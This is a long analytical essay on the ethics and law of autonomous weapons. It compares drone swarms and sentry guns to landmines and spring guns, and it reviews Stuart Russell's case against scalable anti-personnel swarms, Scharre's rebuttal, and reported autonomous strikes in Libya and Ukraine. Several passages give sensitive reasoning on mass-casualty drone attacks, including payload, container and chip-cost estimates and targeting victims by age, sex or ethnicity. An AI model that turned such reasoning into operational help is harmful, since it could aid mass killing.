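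The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", quoted in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*. Mines that vehicles set off fall outside the ban, even if they also explode when someone tampers with them. The treaty also lets a soldier watch a path and set off a charge by hand. So it forbids a weapon only if it is meant for people and no person decides when it explodes. The ICRC uses the words "presence, proximity or contact" in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which suggests that it considers these weapons closely comparable to anti-personnel mines.

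Campaigners won the ban mainly because a mine laid to protect a trench is just as deadly to the family that ploughs the field ten years later. In 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee estimated that more than 100 million mines were probably scattered around the world, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Talks under the CCW had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree, so Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, according to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

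Landmines and other leftover explosives still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and 84% of them were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use and production. That fits Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war lay mines and casualties reached 1,891. In Syria, however, casualties rose by more than half to 1,602 because people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Syrian figure better illustrates why states wanted a ban that applied even to armies defending themselves.

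#### Why five states left

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty, the first states to do so. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal because, they said, the military threat from Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" (TRT World, *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*). They wanted every available means of deterrence and defence, and promised to keep protecting civilians as IHL requires. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

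A withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention takes effect six months after the state notifies the UN. Lithuania's took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). Poland followed on 20 February, when its deputy defence minister said the country would use anti-personnel mines to defend its eastern border, according to Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026).

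The five states' plans differ. When Estonia announced its intention to leave, it said it had no current plans to use such mines. Finland intends to start producing a million in 2028. Poland wants almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That would be more than 20 for every metre of its land border with Russia and Belarus, although Polish officials have also talked of exporting some to allies. Production could begin by the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

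Ukraine has not left the treaty but says it has suspended it for the duration of the war. It has made and used anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped ones. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a party that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal ends remains bound until the war ends. Lebanon joined recently, during a conflict of its own, and the treaty now has 162 parties.

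Opponents of the withdrawals doubt that mines are worth having. An article on ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian information service, argued that mines may harm a state's own citizens more than its enemies. This is a serious objection to laying mines on one's own land, where citizens will live near them after the war. But it doesn't show that mines would be useless against an invasion, and the five governments are presumably willing to accept some later risk to farmers in order to slow down Russian infantry.

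#### How a swarm differs from a minefield

A swarm over a strip of land does the same job as a minefield, but its owners can recall it, and it has to land when its batteries run down. The argument about the family ploughing its field is therefore much weaker against swarms, though drones that crash with live warheads still leave explosives behind.

The argument about telling soldiers from civilians carries over more fully. A mine reacts to a footstep, whether a soldier's or a child's. A drone has better sensors, and how much they help depends on how well it recognises what they detect. But if the swarm is programmed to attack whatever enters the strip, better sensors make no difference, because everyone who enters fits the target profile.

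Unlike a mine, a drone can also go and find people. A swarm that guards a border can quickly be sent across it, so neighbouring countries have more reason to fear a swarm than a minefield.

### Spring guns and sentry guns

Private citizens have also built defensive weapons of this kind. A spring gun is a firearm rigged so that an intruder sets it off. The best-known American case about one is *Katko v. Briney*, which the Supreme Court of Iowa decided in 1971.

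Edward and Bertha Briney owned an old, unoccupied farmhouse. Intruders broke in repeatedly over about ten years, although the couple boarded up the windows and posted "no trespassing" signs. In 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. They first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at Bertha's suggestion to hit an intruder's legs. Marvin Katko, who had come to look for old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg.

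Katko pleaded guilty to larceny. A jury still awarded him $30,000, and the court upheld the award. It held that owners may not use deadly force merely to protect property, and that they may not do with a device what they have no right to do in person. If Edward had been sitting in the bedroom and seen a man come in to steal some jars, he could not lawfully have shot him.

The court's reasoning in the Iowa farmhouse case suggests a useful test for a weapon that acts in its owner's absence, which is whether a soldier in its place could rightly shoot. The ruling has no authority in war, and the comparison is imperfect because the Brineys could call the sheriff, while a country facing invasion has nobody to call.

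Whether a border sentry gun counts as defensive depends on the circumstances. In peacetime, a guard may not kill somebody merely for crossing a border, so a gun that does so automatically is a larger version of a spring gun, a trap rigged to shoot intruders. During an invasion, a soldier may shoot enemy soldiers who cross, but not refugees who cross at the same spot.

South Korea's SGR-A1 gun, which Samsung developed for the border with North Korea, is the usual example. The organiser of the 2015 letter wrote in The Conversation that it has an automatic mode in which it identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away unless they unambiguously raise their hands. He is a campaigner, and other accounts say that an operator must give the order to fire. If he is right, the gun applies a looser rule than a conscientious guard would, because it treats everyone who fails to surrender as an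 attacker, including a lost farmer who doesn't raise his hands because he hasn't seen the gun.

The zone between the two Koreas is fenced, mined and almost empty, so very few people wander into it by accident. That is a much better argument for the gun than that it is defensive, but it applies to few other borders. Warning signs can reduce the number of people who stray in, but a civilian who ignores one and walks into a forbidden field is still protected, because IHL withdraws a civilian's protection only while he takes a direct part in hostilities.

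### Who counts as an attacker

In *Killing in War* (2009), the Oxford moral philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a person is liable to defensive harm if he is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm and if harming him is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. A liable person has lost his right not to suffer that harm, so defenders do not wrong him by inflicting it.

A crew that launches drones at a power station in a war of aggression is liable. Conscripts in that crew bear less responsibility, but McMahan thinks it is usually enough to make them liable if the alternative is that innocent people die. A farmer who strays into the strip is not liable, because he threatens nobody. A child who carries a stranger's parcel without knowing that it holds a bomb is dangerous, perhaps more so than any soldier nearby, but is not liable because the child is not responsible for the danger.

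McMahan's account supports the just war test. Soldiers who resist an invasion have done nothing to lose their rights, so the invader wrongs them by firing on them with a sentry gun, even to protect its own camp. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another. McMahan rejects this as a moral claim but accepts that the law should treat both sides alike, because each would otherwise claim the privileges of the side with the just cause.

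The philosopher Seth Lazar objected in 2010 that McMahan has to decide how much responsibility makes a person liable to attack. If a little is enough, many civilians who pay taxes or work in arms factories are liable too, but if a lot is needed, many frightened conscripts are not. This is a real problem for McMahan's theory, but it matters less for a weapon, because no sensor can measure responsibility. The swarm over the strip uses location as a substitute, and how well that works depends on who is likely to be there.

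Suppose 30 people enter the strip in an ordinary month. Three are enemy scouts, and the rest are smugglers, migrants and farmers looking for their cattle. If the swarm attacks all of them, 90% of its victims are not attackers. On the first day of an invasion, 2,000 soldiers enter, along with 20 villagers fleeing them. If the swarm again attacks everyone, only 1% of its victims are not attackers. It kills nearly as many innocent people as before, but it stops an assault rather than three scouts.

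A state could therefore make the strip far more defensible by keeping the swarm on the ground until an invasion begins. Poland has a similar idea for its mines. According to Demining EOD Tech's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*, the Polish prime minister wants to be able to mine the border within 48 hours if a threat arises, which implies leaving it unmined until then. The 20 villagers would remain a problem. A commander could leave them a marked way out, but the soldiers might use it too.

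#### People who flee, surrender or stray

Fleeing soldiers are the least protected. Under IHL a retreating soldier is still a lawful target, because he may regroup and fight again. McMahan's condition of necessity is stricter: if the man has thrown away his rifle and is running for home, killing him averts nothing, so he is no longer liable to be killed, even though he hasn't formally surrendered. A swarm that pursues people out of the strip will therefore kill some of them lawfully but wrongly. Ending the pursuit at the edge of the strip would be an easy limit to set, and would barely hinder a defender whose aim is to hold the land.

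Law and morality both protect soldiers who surrender, whether or not a machine can recognise the gesture. A swarm that attacks whatever enters the strip creates a further problem, because a soldier may have to cross it to surrender to the defenders, and the swarm will attack him when he does.

The legal protection of someone who strays into a defended area depends on who they are. A civilian keeps every protection, but the law lets defenders attack an enemy soldier whether he is advancing or lost.

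#### Imminence

In ordinary self-defence, the attack generally has to be imminent, meaning that it is about to happen and the defender cannot safely wait. A person may not shoot a neighbour on Monday for planning to attack them on Friday. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), this condition no longer applies once a war has begun, so soldiers may attack enemy soldiers who are asleep. Striking launchers before they fire is then lawful even if no attack is imminent.

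Different rules apply before a war has begun. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara river and burned the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers still use his words as the standard for striking first. Somebody still has to judge that there is no time to deliberate. A weapon programmed to hit launchers as soon as they appear ready to fire could start a war based on a sensor reading.

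The condition exists because force used early is more often a mistake. The launch crew might be on an exercise, or their government might back down. A state with good air defences, such as a battery with time to engage a whole formation twice, can wait until the drones are in the air, when it is clear that an attack has begun. A state without them is under more pressure to destroy the launchers before they fire. Having interceptors that pass the target test therefore weakens the case for autonomous weapons that fail it.

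### Whether a defensive purpose changes public opinion

Lawyers and campaigners argue about public opinion partly because of the Martens clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested whether Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on how the weapons are presented. He asked one group about the weapons without any context, and told others that the weapons would protect American troops from attack or that they were more effective than the alternatives.

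Without context, 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when respondents read that the weapons were useful or protected troops. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons offend the public conscience.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed these weapons, attacked that conclusion in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that a researcher who tells people that a weapon is necessary and works well is measuring how far they will set their conscience aside. She also complained that Horowitz gave only reasons in favour and no scenario in which the weapons malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She put opposition at 50% after the favourable framing, which is no lower than the 48% without it, so the two figures may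 come from different questions. They don't show how far opinion moved.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others. He also acknowledged that he had used a convenience sample, not a representative one.

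Horowitz is more convincing about what his experiment can show, since governments will certainly present these weapons as a way of protecting soldiers. Carpenter is right that it doesn't show what people would think after hearing both sides. But the experiment is weaker evidence about defence than either of them might suggest. An invading army also has troops to protect, so protecting troops is not the same as defending a country. By the five tests, the description Horowitz gave his respondents could fit anything from a ship's gun to a swarm clearing snipers out of an occupied town. Good Authority reported that when Carpenter asked supporters in her survey to explain their answers in their own words, they also wrote mostly about the need to protect "our troops", and seldom about sparing civilians.

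Later polls have found strong opposition. In a December 2020 Ipsos survey, 62% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for that survey. An American poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank rather than a campaign group, also found only 21% in favour of developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons.

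*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the most informative recent survey, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. The countries included China, Finland, Taiwan and the United States. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, including Finland, which left the Mine Ban Treaty the same month, and Taiwan, whose defence is often cited by supporters of autonomous swarms.

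The survey's respondents were not asked whether they would accept autonomous force if it were defensive. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI in general, which suggests that feeling threatened makes it more acceptable. Respondents were also more favourable to non-lethal uses than to lethal ones. If they count shooting down an empty drone as non-lethal, as Murray does, they may draw the line between defence and offence in roughly the same place as the target test.

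## Stuart Russell's case against autonomous weapons

Russell worries more about autonomous weapons that kill the people they were sent to kill than about ones that kill the wrong people. Campaigners first opposed the weapons because a machine might kill the wrong person. Russell thinks it was a strategic mistake to put this fear first, and he expects such errors to become rarer as the technology improves.

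Russell's main objection is that a few people could launch as many autonomous weapons as they can buy, because the weapons need no supervision. Small lethal drones could be very cheap, so a small group could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb would, and could choose its victims by age, sex or ethnicity. He concludes that governments should ban such weapons before factories make them by the million.

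### From an email to "Slaughterbots"

In February 2013, Human Rights Watch emailed Russell asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. The email warned that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell had spent decades on AI and more than ten years on ways to verify the nuclear test ban, but the request puzzled him. He suggested that computer scientists might start with a professional code against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. He tells this story in his 2022 essay "Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons" in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

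Two years later he addressed the CCW in Geneva. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics told him 18 months at most. Russell compared the weapons to a chess program, whose author presses "start" but doesn't choose its moves. He doubted that moral appeals would sway governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. The speech pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela much more than it pleased the Americans and the British.

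That July he helped launch the open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. Newspapers covered the letter widely but kept illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator, which Russell thought made people dismiss it as science fiction. He and a team of filmmakers made "Slaughterbots", a short film, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In the film, the head of an arms company shows an audience a tiny quadcopter that can kill selected people in large numbers. Unknown attackers then use such drones against the US Congress and university students in several countries.

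The film opened at the CCW meeting of November 2017, and millions of people watched it online. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI believed that the sales pitch was real. But the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing weapons that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell recalled answering that, with three good graduate students, he could build a drone in six to eight weeks that would enter the United Nations building and find the ambassador.

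### A million rifles and a million drones

Russell calls a weapon scalable if its users can do more damage simply by having more of it. Kalashnikov rifles are not scalable, he argues in *Robots in war*, a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum. A million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and it takes more or less a whole country to support that many soldiers. A few people would be enough to acquire and program a million autonomous weapons.

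Like the rifles, remotely piloted drones each need a person to operate them during an attack, so Russell is right that the danger comes from autonomy. "A few people" is probably too low, since somebody has to charge, load and release a million drones. But that is warehouse work, and the people doing it could finish before the attack began, without seeing anyone die.

He also imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, which is enough to kill someone at close range. He estimates that a shipping container could hold a million of these drones, but he describes the scenario as speculative.

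The volume is about right for a million drones. A forty-foot container holds roughly 67 cubic metres, so each drone would have 67 cubic centimetres, about the volume of two table-tennis balls, with nothing left over for packing or launch equipment. Range is a more serious difficulty, because a drone of that size can carry only a very small battery. If it flies for five minutes at ten metres a second, it covers three kilometres, and it has to find its victim in that time, so the container would have to be inside the city or right beside it.

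A million drones would also kill far fewer than a million people. Russell told the CCW that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, and that an attacker worried about failures could send three drones at each target instead of one. If each drone fails independently, three will kill their target 99.2% of the time, but a million drones could then target only about 333,000 people. The death toll would still be higher than most estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

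#### Choosing victims by category

Russell writes that a swarm, unlike a nuclear bomb, could kill selectively, targeting all the males in a city between 12 and 60, or all the members of a religious or ethnic group, while leaving the buildings intact. He adds that the killing could grow smoothly from ten deaths to a hundred thousand, without crossing any line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

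Software can estimate a person's sex and rough age from a picture, with some errors. It can't identify a person's religion this way, but an attacker could use photographs or addresses from a government register instead. Mistakes might not deter someone planning a massacre, though an army that means to obey the law could not accept them. For the same reason, Russell is not persuaded by the claim that robots will save civilians, which assumes that people will use them only where they would have used soldiers.

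Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms who joined Russell on the podcast, also thinks swarms could be weapons of mass destruction, partly because he expects that nobody could fully control the harm done by a large swarm, as with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If one drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier and passes this on to 10,000 others, the swarm has made the mistake 10,000 times. Better engineering would help with this danger, but not with the one Russell describes, in which the swarm does what it is told.

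### What Russell would ban

In *Robots in war*, Russell defines the weapons he opposes as those that can locate, select and attack human targets without human intervention. He does not want to ban all military AI, and he does not object here to remotely piloted drones or to antimissile systems, which he calls autonomous but not lethal because they attack missiles. His ban would therefore allow the Phalanx and a battery of interceptor drones, but it would prohibit a swarm that attacks everyone who enters a strip of land, even if the swarm's owner also owns the land.

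Russell is less consistent about weapons that attack vehicles and equipment. On the podcast he said that the radar-hunting Harpy seemed to meet all the criteria for a lethal autonomous weapon. Yet the Harpy attacks equipment, and swarms of battle tanks hardly worry him.

Russell's narrower fallback proposal would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. Supporters and opponents of a ban discussed this idea in late 2019 at the physicist Max Tegmark's house in Boston. There was a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, but nobody could have the small drones that might fill a shipping container. On the podcast, Russell mentioned payload limits of five or 20 kilograms as examples.

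Russell regards this as better than nothing. But he fears that it would establish the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit, and that a black market would appear.

A ban based on size alone would also cover interceptor drones, whose warheads are small. To exclude them, the ban would have to apply only to anti-personnel weapons, as Russell intends. Inspectors can weigh a drone, but its target profile is software, which the owner could change from drones to people after the inspectors leave. An interceptor built to chase aircraft in open sky would be poorly suited to killing a person in a street, so the risk is lower for specialised designs than for an ordinary quadcopter with a camera.

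### Reported attacks on people

Russell's essay cites a 2021 UN report on a 2020 attack on retreating fighters in Libya. The weapons used included the Kargu, a Turkish quadcopter about the size of a dinner plate. The UN experts wrote that the fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The experts did not establish that a Kargu had killed anyone in that mode. Russell also says the attack broke the rule of military necessity because the men were in full retreat, but retreating soldiers are generally lawful targets.

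Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, reports drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a test in Ukraine two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to a chosen area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and searched it for targets by themselves. According to 24 Kanal, the drones had no link to their operators and sent back no video. The Ukrainians later sent piloted drones to look at the area, and Kokhanovskyy said they found a couple of soldiers and one truck.

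Nobody has published a recording of the test. Kokhanovskyy's side inferred the deaths from bodies on a battlefield where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people, and he makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed. It is still plausible, because drones in 2024 could do everything he describes. 24 Kanal reports that Ukraine did not repeat the experiment because its rules effectively require a person to make the final decision to strike.

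#### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence comes from 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone that carries explosives, blew up near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

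People had sent the drone towards the petrol station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* explains that onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then chose the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

Ukrainian investigators found terrain images and a list of target types on the Russian drone's unencrypted computer. About half a dozen drones had flown together without radio traffic. The investigators belong to one side of the war, but code and wreckage are much better evidence than a manufacturer's recollection.

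The case fits Russell's warning less well than the headlines suggest. The drone was searching for propane tanks, which makes it an anti-materiel weapon. It killed three people because it flew badly. A ban on weapons that select human targets might not have covered it. The ICRC's proposal would have covered it, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature.

An interviewee who discussed the strike with LB.ua said that Russia trains its systems to hit any moving object and doesn't care whether it is a civilian. He gave no evidence for this, and the software recovered in Zaporizhzhia searched for stationary objects. He also said that Russia's use of AI in weapons could hardly be called "mass" so far.

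#### What has not happened

No public report describes a mass attack on people by an autonomous swarm. The largest reported attack of this kind involved ten drones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls them a swarm, though it is unclear whether they coordinated.

Russell was right about feasibility. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, drones were hunting soldiers by themselves less than seven years after the Russian ambassador said this was decades away, and Russia itself sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia. Russell also said on the podcast that battlefields might become almost empty of people because nobody could survive under so many drones. Parts of the front in Ukraine now look like that, though human pilots fly most of the drones there.

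His prediction about scale is harder to check. In 2021 he thought that a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb could produce mass swarms in less than two years. No government is known to have tried. Perhaps piloted drones are good enough for now, or perhaps Ukraine, the country with the most experience, has been held back by its rule that a human must make the final decision. Neither explanation is a strong reason to expect that mass swarms won't be built in the next ten years.

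### The exchange with Paul Scharre

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, criticized the film a month after it appeared. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he accepted that somebody could build the film's drone and that terrorists would attack people with small drones, but he disputed that such attacks could grow into mass killing. Russell and Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute.

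#### Whether anyone would build them by the million

Scharre saw no evidence that governments planned to mass-produce small drones to kill civilians. The autonomous weapons he had studied were meant for fighting other armies, and he thought their owners could not easily use them against a population.

Russell and his co-authors answered that the film showed where the technology would lead if no treaty stopped it, so the absence of such plans in 2017 proved little. On the podcast, Russell said he had heard officials in the White House insist that the United States would never use weapons in this way. He thought this was naive, even if they meant it, because others would get hold of any weapons that American factories produced.

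Scharre's argument is weaker in one respect now that Russia and Ukraine build small explosive drones by the million each year. Pilots steer nearly all of them, but making one autonomous is partly a matter of adding software and a small computer. The Molniya drone uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which starts at $249. A million of these computers would cost $249 million, about as much as 62 Patriot missiles. That is beyond the budget of most terrorists but well within that of a medium-sized state, and a drone the size of a shoe-polish tin would need a smaller and probably cheaper chip.

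He still has a point about what the drones would be used for. Armies have bought these drones to destroy vehicles and kill soldiers at the front, and a three-gram charge is of little use against a truck or a soldier in a helmet and body armour. The container full of tiny drones would be useful mainly for killing civilians, so fewer governments would buy it.

#### Whether a net would stop them

In the film, nothing can stop the drones. Scharre called this farce. He pointed out that the US government was developing many ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. If larger drones blew holes in a wall to let the others in, people could put up another layer behind it. He thought that a weapon a net can stop is not a weapon of mass destruction, and that the costs heavily favoured a defender who stays put.

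Russell and his allies did not believe any defence then available would reliably stop such an attack. Interceptors have improved greatly since, but those now used in Ukraine chase aircraft far larger than a drone the size of a shoe polish tin.

Zaporizhzhia has tried Scharre's remedy. Its defences now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The nets presumably help, or people wouldn't go to this trouble. But nets protect only what is underneath them, and the three people who died on 6 July were already sheltering.

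Scharre's case is stronger than it looks when applied to the smallest drones. A drone with three grams of explosive and five minutes of battery can't easily get through a closed window, so most people could go indoors and wait once they knew what was happening. The container in Russell's scenario would therefore be most dangerous to a crowd in the open during the first few minutes, and much less dangerous to a city that had been warned. An attacker could use bigger drones, but far fewer would fit in the container.

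#### Whether terrorists would get them

Scharre wrote that governments do not give terrorists hand grenades, rocket launchers or machine guns, and he saw no reason to expect governments to lose control of military drones. He also argued that a treaty would not stop someone from fitting explosives to a hobby drone at home.

Russell and his co-authors replied that weapons made in large numbers do reach terrorists. Russell's favourite example is the Kalashnikov, and he says 75 million of them are in private hands. Kallenborn was more doubtful. He told Russell that a swarm of large ground vehicles would spread much less easily than quadcopters, and that even rich terrorist groups have failed with complicated weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, but failed so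 badly that a member who fell into the vat was unharmed.

Russell answered that terrorists have to make biological weapons themselves because no company sells them, whereas companies already advertise autonomous drones. This is a good reply, at least for finished weapons. It also fits his view that a treaty should stop mass production, because a black market needs a factory to supply it.

Scharre is right that no treaty can keep homemade drones out of the hands of a determined group. Russell's remark that three graduate students could build an assassin drone in a term supports this. But Russell's main fear is an attack by a million drones, which students can't build.

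### Bogosian's doubts and Trager's alternative

Kyle Bogosian reviewed the arguments in *On AI Weapons*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. He concluded that autonomous weapons were somewhat more likely to be good than bad, with a lot of uncertainty, and that campaigning against them was not worth the effort. He advised people who still opposed them to work directly for an international treaty instead of encouraging hostility to the weapons in Western countries. Presumably he feared that such hostility would restrain only the governments that listen to their citizens.

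His advice about a treaty is compatible with Russell's case, since Russell also wants a rule that binds everyone. They disagree more deeply about how to weigh a small chance of an enormous massacre against more ordinary benefits, such as fewer dead soldiers. If Russell is even roughly right about how many people such a massacre could kill, a modest probability of one would outweigh many of those benefits.

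Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies the international governance of AI, thinks a complete ban is out of reach. In *Killer Robots Are Here—and We Need to Regulate Them* (2022), an article for Foreign Policy, he and Laura Luca argued that governments should instead try to stop the weapons from spreading, as they have done with nuclear weapons. The states that already have the technology would keep it and agree to control who else gets it. The United States and Russia would have to give up much less than under a ban, so they are more likely to accept this approach.

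As a first step, Kallenborn suggested that the UN Security Council could extend Resolution 1540 to drone swarms. The resolution obliges every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

Drones are difficult to restrict because they have no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make. Nvidia says its Jetson modules are not available in Russia, but Ukrainian investigators have found them in four families of Russian weapons. Second-hand dealers sell the modules, and US export controls cover the large chips in data centres but not these. Governments might do better to watch sales of finished weapons, military explosives and detonators. An order for a million detonators, enough for a million drones, would be hard to explain as a hobbyist's purchase.

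Trager's approach also leaves the weapons with governments. Terrorists have killed far fewer people than states have, and governments that already had armies committed many of the worst massacres. Non-proliferation would do nothing to stop a government that was allowed to have drone swarms from using them on its own citizens.

### Soldiers who might refuse

A ruler who wants demonstrators shot has to find people willing to do it. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argued that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with fully autonomous weapons would not have to fear this. Russell made the same point in 2016, writing that the weapons suit repression because they are "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy".

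In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that autocrats today are limited by what the people who carry out their orders are willing to do. He fears that a handful of people, or one, could command an army of drones without anyone else's consent. He worries about democracies too, because their safeguards also depend partly on officials and soldiers who can refuse.

Suppose each person ordered to fire on a crowd has a 1% chance of refusing. Among 10,000 soldiers, about 100 will refuse, and others may follow when they see it. If ten technicians can launch a swarm instead, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them refuses. The ruler can also vet ten people for loyalty much more carefully than 10,000.

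Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has always been unreliable protection. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army entered the city without him and killed at least hundreds of people. Still, a government that expects refusals has reason to hesitate, and in Leipzig that October the East German security forces did not fire on a crowd of about 70,000.

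The same concentration of control could endanger the ruler. If it takes only ten people to launch the swarm, that many could use it for a coup, and a foreign intelligence service that hacked its software might do the same. A cautious dictator might therefore prefer soldiers. But this risk to the ruler should not reassure the public much, because whoever carried out a successful coup would then control the weapons. Bogosian, who rejects most of the campaign against autonomous weapons, thinks its members should worry much more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

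This argument holds whether or not the weapons make mistakes, and it applies most strongly to weapons that attack people. An interceptor that recognises only other drones is useless against a crowd. If a drone must wait for someone to approve each attack, that person can refuse, but an operator who approves a target every twenty seconds can still do the work of many riflemen.

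## Whether machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers

Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but some also kill civilians without orders. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually do better. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that fewer civilians would die if robots broke the law of war less often than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly.

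### Robots without fear or anger

Arkin's first reason is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a driver reach under his seat may shoot, because waiting could get the soldier killed. A robot can wait to see whether the driver pulls out a gun or his papers, because the army would lose only a machine if the driver shot it.

Robots also don't get angry or avenge a dead friend. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Arkin adds that robots could carry better sensors and combine information faster. He thinks the crew of the Vincennes fitted new information to what they already expected, which robots need not do. A robot on patrol with soldiers could also report any crimes they commit, which might deter some of them.

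Flying a drone remotely already removes the pilot's fear, since the pilot may be sitting safely in another country. So Arkin's case for replacing that pilot with a machine depends on the pilot's anger, bias and indifference. He says that abuses of the piloted Predator and Reaper drones are well documented, and he worries that distance makes killing feel unreal.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Arkin also lists the troops' attitudes, including the 17% who thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

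| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

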